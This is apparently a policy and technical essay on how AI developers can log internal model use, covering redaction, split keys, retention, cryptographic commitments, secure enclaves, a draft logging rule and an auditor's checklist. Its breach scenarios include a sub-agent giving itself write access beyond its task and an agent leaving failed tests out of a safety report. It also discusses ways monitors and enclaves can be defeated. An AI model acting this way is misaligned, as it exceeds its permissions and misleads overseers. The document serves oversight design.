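The gateway can scan each request before saving it and replace anything that looks like a password or access key with a label. This works well for credentials because many have a fixed length or prefix. If the software computes the label from the credential and a secret key, the same credential always gets the same label, so an investigator can tell that two sessions used it without seeing the credential itself.

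Once the scanner removes passages from a transcript, a replay no longer starts from the exact text the model received. A hash commitment to the edited transcript also can't show what was removed, so the developer can hash each passage separately and keep the hashes of the removed ones.

Removing sensitive research from logs works badly. OpenAI told the court that its process for removing identifying details leaves confidential source code in place, since code doesn't identify anyone. A filter strict enough to remove training methods from a coding session would remove most of the session. Even personal details are hard to remove fully. In its filing, OpenAI noted that AOL released the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, and two *Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches.

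Filters can also remove too much. In January 2026 the magistrate judge called OpenAI's redactions to the 20 million conversations "frankly mindboggling" and ordered the company to redo them and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises the publishers' complaint that the redactions hid the names of news outlets and reporters, which they needed to search for. OpenAI could redo the work because it still had the originals, but such mistakes are permanent if a filter runs at capture and keeps no original.

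A developer can encrypt each transcript and divide the key among several parties, such as its security team, an outside auditor and a regulator, so that opening the transcript takes any two of them. In a toy version, the key is 42. The developer picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line y = 42 + 15x. The three parties receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key. One point isn't enough, because lines with many different heights at x = 0 pass through it. Real systems use remainders and far larger numbers, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

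If each holder has an independent 5% chance of having its share stolen, a thief has a 0.7% chance of getting two, compared with 5% for a single key. If each holder also has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, there is a 0.7% chance that two are lost and the transcripts become unreadable. Requiring all three shares would raise that chance to 14%.

Split keys slow investigations down. A monitor needs readable text, so it has to run before the gateway encrypts the transcript, and anyone following up an alert at night needs a second keyholder to be available. For a search as large as Anthropic's scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, another party would have to agree to open every one of them. Split keys also don't stop someone who controls the gateway from copying the text before it is encrypted.

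Transcripts of the most hazardous work, such as biological tests and working attacks, can go in a separate store that only a few cleared readers can open. OpenAI did something similar with the chats it preserved for the court, which it says only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Sorting transcripts by project is safer than having a classifier sort them by their text, because a classifier will miss some of the dangerous ones. The metadata should stay in the main log so that reviewers who can't open the separate store can still see that the sessions took place.

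If few people can read the logs, few can notice that something is wrong, and they may all work on the project under review. An attack spread across both stores is also harder to reconstruct.

**Inspection on the developer's premises** keeps the records in the building. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An inspector with six eight-hour days who spends 20 minutes on each transcript can read 144 of them. To cover more, the inspector has to use the developer's search tools and trust the developer's claim that they search all the logs. If the inspector can't take copies, nobody else can recheck the findings later unless the developer preserves the originals. The inspector can ask for this and take away hashes of the transcripts, which would show whether the originals had been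 changed.

For material too sensitive to share even on these terms, Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-generated summaries or analyses. An auditor who receives only a summary can't tell what it leaves out. For example, a summary of the Mythos 5 run might simply have repeated the model's statement that nothing was real.

A developer can publish a summary of a report and send the rest to the regulator in a confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues recommend this for defences against insiders, because a public description could help a malicious employee evade them. They consider evidence about misbehaving models more suitable for publication. Independent researchers can't check a confidential annex for errors, so the regulator needs staff who can. The annex also contains only what the developer chose to include, so it can't replace access to the logs.

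### How outside review has worked

METR has the most experience of reviewing developers' confidential material, and the terms of its reviews have changed quickly. In October 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and the redactions to the public version. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance and found that the public version marked them accurately. Such reviews are useful because readers have no other way to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing.

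Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader pilot in February and March 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication. They could not veto it, but they could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions.

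Any company could also leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR says that it depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected the terms and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It concludes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

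Later reviews had closer access to the records. METR spent six days on site at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack, without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

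METR's agreement with Anthropic on the cybersecurity incidents comes closer to this. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, which lets METR look for cases Anthropic missed, and it permits employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs, but both sides must agree to an extension, so Anthropic could refuse one.

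On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that the team has six researchers, who may publish their conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information. A rule based on this arrangement would have to specify who decides what is sensitive.

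Transcripts could leak through outside reviewers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls including physical or built-in security keys for logging in, approved devices and a list of programs that may run on its computers. METR's researchers can open transcripts only from models they have permission to access. A logging rule could require the same controls of anyone who receives transcripts, including the regulator.

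### Can a regulator receive the content?

Developers have a good case against publishing content logs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Publication could also speed up the competition that worries safety researchers. Charnock and colleagues note that if a developer revealed a large shift of compute towards internal use, its rivals might feel compelled to accelerate their own AI research.

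These are arguments against publication, but a regulator with legal authority can receive content in confidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. A statutory right to the records would also prevent a developer from withdrawing when the questions became uncomfortable, as developers could in METR's pilot.

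Developers can reply that a promise of confidentiality doesn't make a regulator's computers secure, and the theft from the Securities and Exchange Commission supports this point. Public-records laws and court orders may also require a regulator to disclose documents it holds, so a legislature that wants developers to hand over content has to address both. These are strong reasons not to send a regulator a second copy of the whole archive, but much weaker reasons to refuse an inspection on the developer's premises, where the regulator can read the transcripts it asks for without removing the attack code or the biological material.

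## Combining the two in one logging rule

An inspector can read a transcript on the developer's premises only if the developer still has it. A logging rule therefore has to set how long the developer must keep each record and what has to happen before anyone deletes it. Several workable designs fall between logging only metadata and logging full content, and a good rule will probably combine a few of them.

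### Keeping content for a short time

The simplest mixed design keeps metadata for years and content for a few weeks. Developers already treat customers' traffic this way. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets the same period for its strongest models, even for business customers whose data it otherwise doesn't store, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work.

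For those 30 days, the developer can prove everything a full content log could. After that, it can prove only who used which model and when. If Anthropic had kept its evaluation transcripts for only 30 days, those from the April attack would have been deleted before it began its search on 23 July.

Suppose breaches take six months to come to light on average, and an undiscovered breach is equally likely to surface on any day. The share that surfaces while the text still exists is then

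1 − e^(−R/180),

where R is the retention period in days. That gives 15% for 30 days, 39% for 90 days and 87% for a year.

A developer can improve on this by keeping a transcript longer when a monitor flags it. Anthropic keeps flagged customer text for up to two years. However, transcripts the monitor misses are still deleted on schedule, and those are the ones an investigator is most likely to want later.

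The choice of which flag triggers the longer retention period also matters. In the earlier example of a monitor followed by a filter, 80% of the harmful records are kept longer if the monitor's first flag triggers the extension, but only 32% if the filter's output does. Keeping every transcript the monitor flags takes little storage, since 9,000 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each come to about seven gigabytes a week.

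Some triggers, such as a tip or a report from an employee, come from outside the monitor. The developer then has to suspend deletion of all related sessions, and it needs metadata to find those that share an account, project, model version or parent session. It also has to act quickly. If deletion runs every night and the legal team takes three days to order a hold, the three oldest days of transcripts will be lost.

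### Commitments and an inspector's random sample

A developer can keep the content itself and give an outsider cryptographic commitments to it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes two ledgers of commitments, one for inputs and outputs and one for model checkpoints. A server hashes whatever it loads and checks the hash against the ledgers. The design proves that a transcript is the one the developer committed to. It fails if an output is never logged, or if the log holds a plausible answer while something else leaves the data centre.

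Some vendors would keep the hash and discard the text. A hash can confirm a transcript that someone else supplies, but nobody can turn it back into a prompt. Data443, which sells such a product, argues in *Why Logging AI Prompts Creates Compliance Risk* that metadata and a hash chain satisfy auditors, and wrongly claims that the records can be recovered from the chain. Keeping only the hash and metadata may be enough for a company showing that it applied a privacy filter, but not for one that has to find out what its agents did.

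*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a compromise for commercial model services. The server commits to the numerical scores behind each choice of token and can delete the underlying data after a set time if nobody asks for an audit. The auditor sends random queries that look like an ordinary user's, so the server can't prepare for them. The stored data take up about one kilobyte per token, roughly 250 times the size of the text, so a developer using this method internally would have to delete the data quickly or apply the method to only a sample.

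Commitments are most useful when an inspector chooses which ones the developer has to open. The developer first lodges a commitment to the month's list of sessions, and the inspector then draws random numbers and asks for those sessions, because a developer that knew the numbers in advance could leave awkward sessions off the list. The inspector should draw from the metadata list rather than the content store, since a draw from the content store can never select a missing transcript.

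A random sample will usually miss a rare breach, and it is weaker if the developer can refuse requests. If an inspector finds no breaches in 300 sampled sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of all sessions that contain one. If the developer withholds three of the 300 as too sensitive, the inspector has to count them as possible breaches, and the limit rises to about 2.6%. A logging rule should require the developer to show such sessions to an inspector with the right clearance instead of letting it withhold them.

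### Labels and summaries in place of content

A developer can also delete the text and keep what a model concluded from it. Modern systems of this kind began with Clio, which Anthropic built to study customers' conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which one model notes attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software converts the notes into lists of numbers that are close together when the notes have similar meanings, then uses these numbers to group similar notes into clusters. Another model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any that still contain private information.

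Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic transcripts whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

A regulator could use a tool like this to learn which kinds of task a developer gives its internal models. It is badly suited to finding one employee's breach, because that employee's session will end up either in a large cluster, such as debugging code, or in a small one that the software discards.

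Clio's protections also came without a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, supplied one by using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published result. For any possible set of results E,

P(E with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(E without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. Urania adds random noise to the cluster sizes and to the counts of keywords, then has a model write each summary from the selected keywords alone.

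This guarantee conflicts with enforcement. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and a warning appears in 5% of reports when nobody has broken the rule. One forbidden conversation can raise that to at most 2.72 × 5%, or about 14%, so the report can't reliably reveal a single breach.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 customer conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and only the categories and their sizes left the company.

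Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each team first tried its questions on a public set of conversations, which it could read. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff then approved the final questions, Anthropic ran them, and its staff checked every cluster before release, redacting or removing between 1.8% and 3.3%. A group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size, which would make small groups of breaches even harder to see. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that such layered protections can still leak personal details, and they dispute that the Imperial audit ruled this out.

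A badly worded question can also put conversations in misleading categories, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. It withdrew all the results of one Oxford question for this reason. Its guidance warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. A regulator that asks for a count of "concerning sessions" should make sure the classifier can answer "none".

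Nobody can recheck a derived record once the original text is gone. For example, a classifier may reduce a 200,000-token transcript to the label "no concern". Many different transcripts would get the same label, so nobody can recover the text from it, and a better classifier would need that text to check the label.

Suppose a classifier labels a million sessions, ten of which break a rule, and catches six of the ten. The other four have the same label as almost a million harmless sessions. Two years later the developer has a classifier that catches 95% of such breaches. Running it on the old sessions would have an 81% chance of finding all four, but the developer can only do this if it kept the text as well as the labels.

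Developers often keep labels longer than the text they describe. Anthropic keeps flagged customer conversations for up to two years but the classifier's scores for up to seven. A developer that does this should record the classifier's version with each score and keep a random sample of the text for as long as the scores. The sample would show how often the old classifier made common mistakes, but a sample of 1,000 of the million sessions would almost certainly include none of the four missed breaches.

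### Queries inside secure hardware

The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot had to trust its staff to run the approved questions on the right data. Secure hardware could replace part of that trust by providing an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns a secret number into the chip, which the chip uses to sign a report containing a hash of all the software running in the enclave. Anyone can compare that hash with the hash of software they have inspected. The enclave creates a new encryption key each time it starts and includes the public half in the report, so a sender can encrypt data for that software alone.

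A query on a developer's log could work like this:

1. The inspector and developer agree on a program that counts, say, the sessions in which an agent changed a monitoring setting without a second person's approval.
2. The enclave loads the program and signs its hash, which the inspector checks.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted log, and the program checks it against the commitment that the developer lodged earlier.
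4. The program returns the count and nothing else.

The inspector then knows that the agreed program produced this count from records the developer had committed to. The count can still be wrong if the log is incomplete or the program misses some cases. An ordinary program can look for changes to a setting, but searching for sabotage would require a model inside the enclave, and the enclave's protection would have to extend to the accelerator that runs the model.

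*Double Blind Evals* describes two ways to break the scheme. An administrator who can still log in to the enclave can change the code after the chip has signed the hash, and a program that nobody has inspected can copy the data out. The answers can also reveal too much, since twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one session among a million. A rule should therefore limit how many queries an inspector can make and require that the developer see each one. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) offers a way to record what is disclosed. Its prototype writes a signed record of each disclosure before sending the disclosure, and the user and the provider can retrieve the same copy of the record.

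Estimates of when this will be ready depend on the kind of attacker assumed. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates running models in secure hardware as feasible in the near term, although none of the four providers it reviewed offers this through its API. It estimates that developers could comply with a mandate within two to three years. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put secure outside evaluations one to four years away and warned that it was unclear how well existing hardware resists attack. That uncertainty matters especially for internal logs, because the developer would own the machine and have physical access to it.

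Developers are building something similar for customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that automatically checks a customer's stored conversations for misuse. The customer controls the storage or the encryption keys, and OpenAI staff see only an alert's category and severity. OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced the system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic followed in September, after business customers objected to the 30-day rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic's planned system stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer, which then needs staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise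 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

Both systems depend on different parties holding the text and the alerts. With internal use the developer holds both, so a rule would have to separate them, for instance by giving an outside auditor one of the keys and a copy of every alert. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates would be awkward for a log monitor because each new version has a new hash, so an urgent fix would have to wait until the inspector approved it.

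A rule written now should therefore rely on methods that already work. Secure queries could reasonably be added in a few years.

### A draft rule for a developer with 5,000 staff

Larkfield is an invented developer with 5,000 staff, offices in San Francisco and London, 20,000 accelerators and 10^12 tokens of internal use a day. The draft treats use as high-risk if it involves an unreleased model, a version without the normal safeguards, or an agent that can change shared systems.

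1. **Routes.** Larkfield must list every route by which a person or program can query or load a model, including cluster jobs, local copies, contractors' platforms and partners' test environments. Nobody may use a route until its log works.
2. **Fields.** The metadata log must give, for each session or job: its number and its parent's number; the person, agent identity and credential; the route; the start and end times; the model version; the safeguards that were actually running; the system prompt version; the agent's permissions; tokens in, out and reused; tool names; accelerator-hours; the stated purpose and who stated it; and the date on which Larkfield will delete or did delete the content. The content log must hold the full text and the settings needed to replay it.
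3. **Retention.** Larkfield must keep each record for the period in the table below and then delete it, unless clause 5 applies.
4. **Reading.** Monitors may read all content. A person may open a transcript only to follow up a flag, carry out a random audit or pursue a recorded investigation, and a separate log must record each opening. Managers may not use the logs for appraisals, and nobody may search them to identify a person who has reported a concern.
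5. **Holds.** A monitor's first flag keeps the transcript for one extra year. A confirmed incident, an employee's report, an outside tip or a regulator's request stops the deletion of all linked sessions within an hour, until the case closes. If a monitor fails, Larkfield must keep the sessions it missed until a working monitor has read them.
6. **Integrity.** Larkfield must lodge a commitment to each day's records with an outside auditor. It must compare logged accelerator-hours with metered hours and explain any daily gap above 1% of the fleet's capacity. The auditor must send test requests along every route each month.
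7. **Outside access.** Each quarter the auditor draws 300 high-risk sessions and 300 others at random from the metadata list and reads them on Larkfield's premises. The regulator may do the same at any time.

| Record | Ordinary use | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Five years, with codes in place of employee numbers after the first year | The same |
| Content of agent sessions and jobs | 90 days | One year; biological material and working attacks go in a separate store with split keys |
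| Staff chats with a released model that has no tools | Not kept | Does not arise |
| Action records | One year | Three years |
| Labels and scores | As long as the text, then monthly totals only | The same |

Most of these choices could reasonably be stricter or lighter.

| Clause | Reason | Stricter alternative | Lighter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Several failures in 2026 occurred on partners' or contractors' systems | Also require the auditor's approval for each new route | Cover only high-risk use |
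| Fields | A safeguards field would have exposed the contractor gap, and parent numbers link sub-agents to a person | Also keep a hash of every tool result | Leave out tool names and permissions |
| Retention | Anthropic needed seven to eleven months to notice some failures | Three years for all high-risk content | 30 days for all content |
| Reading | Software can look for misconduct without colleagues reading each other's prompts | Require two people to approve each opening | Let one security manager approve openings |
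| Holds | Later filters discard some real breaches | Let any flag hold the whole project's sessions for a year | Hold only what a person has confirmed |
| Integrity | An outside copy of the hash exposes later edits, and metered hours can expose unlogged jobs | Commit hourly and replay a random sample | Commit monthly |
| Outside access | The auditor can choose the records without creating a second archive | Station inspectors on site | Use Larkfield's internal audit team once a year |

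Anthropic's handling of customer data offers some precedent for these tiers. The company keeps content for 30 days, flagged content for up to two years, and a feed of account activity for six years. It also says that no employee can read retained business conversations by default, and that reviewers can't suppress or change the record of their access.

The draft deletes labels with the text because an employee can't contest a label that nobody can check. It exempts private chats because a model without tools can do little damage, and the exemption makes the rest of the log easier to justify under British law. The audit is feasible because 600 transcripts at 20 minutes each take 200 hours, or one working week for a team of five. Gomez and colleagues list limits on the duration and rate of access among the ways to protect sensitive information from auditors. A cap of 50 transcripts per reader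 per day would allow this work and make bulk copying obvious.

### Five breaches

**Use before sign-off.** Larkfield approves a new checkpoint for general use on 10 June. A week earlier, an engineer uses it to write product code but gives the purpose as safety testing, which is exempt from the approval rule. The metadata log shows the same day that the checkpoint was used before approval, but the stated purpose makes the session look exempt. The transcript shows that the work was product code. Larkfield will catch this if it checks exempt sessions against their content within the year.

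**A hidden project.** A small team marks 256 accelerators as under repair and trains a model on them for three weeks without using the scheduler. The project doesn't appear in any query or job log. The meters show 6,144 accelerator-hours a day that Larkfield can't explain. That is 1.3% of the fleet's 480,000, which exceeds the 1% limit on the first full day. A team that took 150 accelerators would stay under the limit at 0.75%. An auditor can cover that case by checking a few machines at random from the repair list.

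Suppose a biologist cleared to use an unfiltered model asks it about a pathogen unrelated to her assigned tests. Every metadata field looks normal. Only the transcript shows the request, and a reviewer also needs to know her assignment to see that the request was prohibited. If the monitor catches 80% of such sessions, she has a one-in-five chance of getting past it. The auditor's sample adds little, because 300 sessions drawn from a million have a 0.03% chance of including hers.

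**An agent acting beyond its task.** An employee tells an agent to speed up a data pipeline. The agent starts a sub-agent, which gives itself write access to another team's storage. The storage system's action record shows the change at once, the parent number traces it to the employee's session, and the transcript shows that nobody asked for it. If the sub-agent had already had write access and misused it, the action record would have looked routine and Larkfield would have depended on the monitor.

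**A breach reported after two years.** A former employee tells the regulator that a manager once had an agent leave failed tests out of a report to the safety committee. No monitor flagged the session, so Larkfield deleted the transcript after a year. The metadata still shows that the manager's agent ran that afternoon and which model it used. If the original test scores survive, comparing them with the report will reveal the omission. But nobody can establish whether the manager ordered it or the agent did it unasked, so the regulator can't prove the manager's breach.

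Keeping all high-risk content for three years would have preserved the proof, but it would also have created a much larger archive of employees' prompts and sensitive research. Larkfield should adopt a narrower amendment that keeps only the sessions that produce evidence for a sign-off decision. There are far fewer of these sessions, and they are the ones people are most likely to dispute years later.

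### An auditor's checklist

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Compare the list of routes with payments to vendors and with the accounts that read model weights | One overall coverage figure with no list of what it counts |
| Choose sessions from the committed metadata list and ask for their content | The developer chooses the sample or offers a folder of examples |
| Ask for a transcript that is one day short of its deletion date, and for one that is a day past it | The first is missing, or the second still exists without a hold |
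| Count flags separately for each route | A route used for red-teaming has had no flags for months |
| Compare stated purposes with scripts and transcripts | Nearly every early session has the label "safety testing" |
| Order a test hold without notice | Deletion stops in the main store but continues in a partner's |
| Check when each commitment reached the outside holder | Several arrived together, shortly after an incident |
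| Read the log of who has opened transcripts | Nobody has opened any, or several people share one account |
| Ask which classifier version produced each label | The number of breaches fell sharply when the classifier changed |
| Ask who has tried to defeat the monitors | Only the team that built them |

Besides the share of planted attacks that the monitors get to a human reviewer, GovAI recommends asking what share of those the reviewer escalates and how long detection takes. The planted attacks also have to resemble real ones, because a monitor can perform well on all of these measures if the attacks are too obvious. Outside testers can help with this. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

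A log can pass every mathematical check and still be of little use. Data443's sample evidence for auditors lists 1,284,902 decisions in a month, an unbroken hash chain and no tampering, and shows that the software allowed 93.5% of requests without changes. An auditor can confirm that nobody has edited the entries, but can't tell whether any requests bypassed the software or whether it should have allowed the ones it did, because the company kept none of the text.
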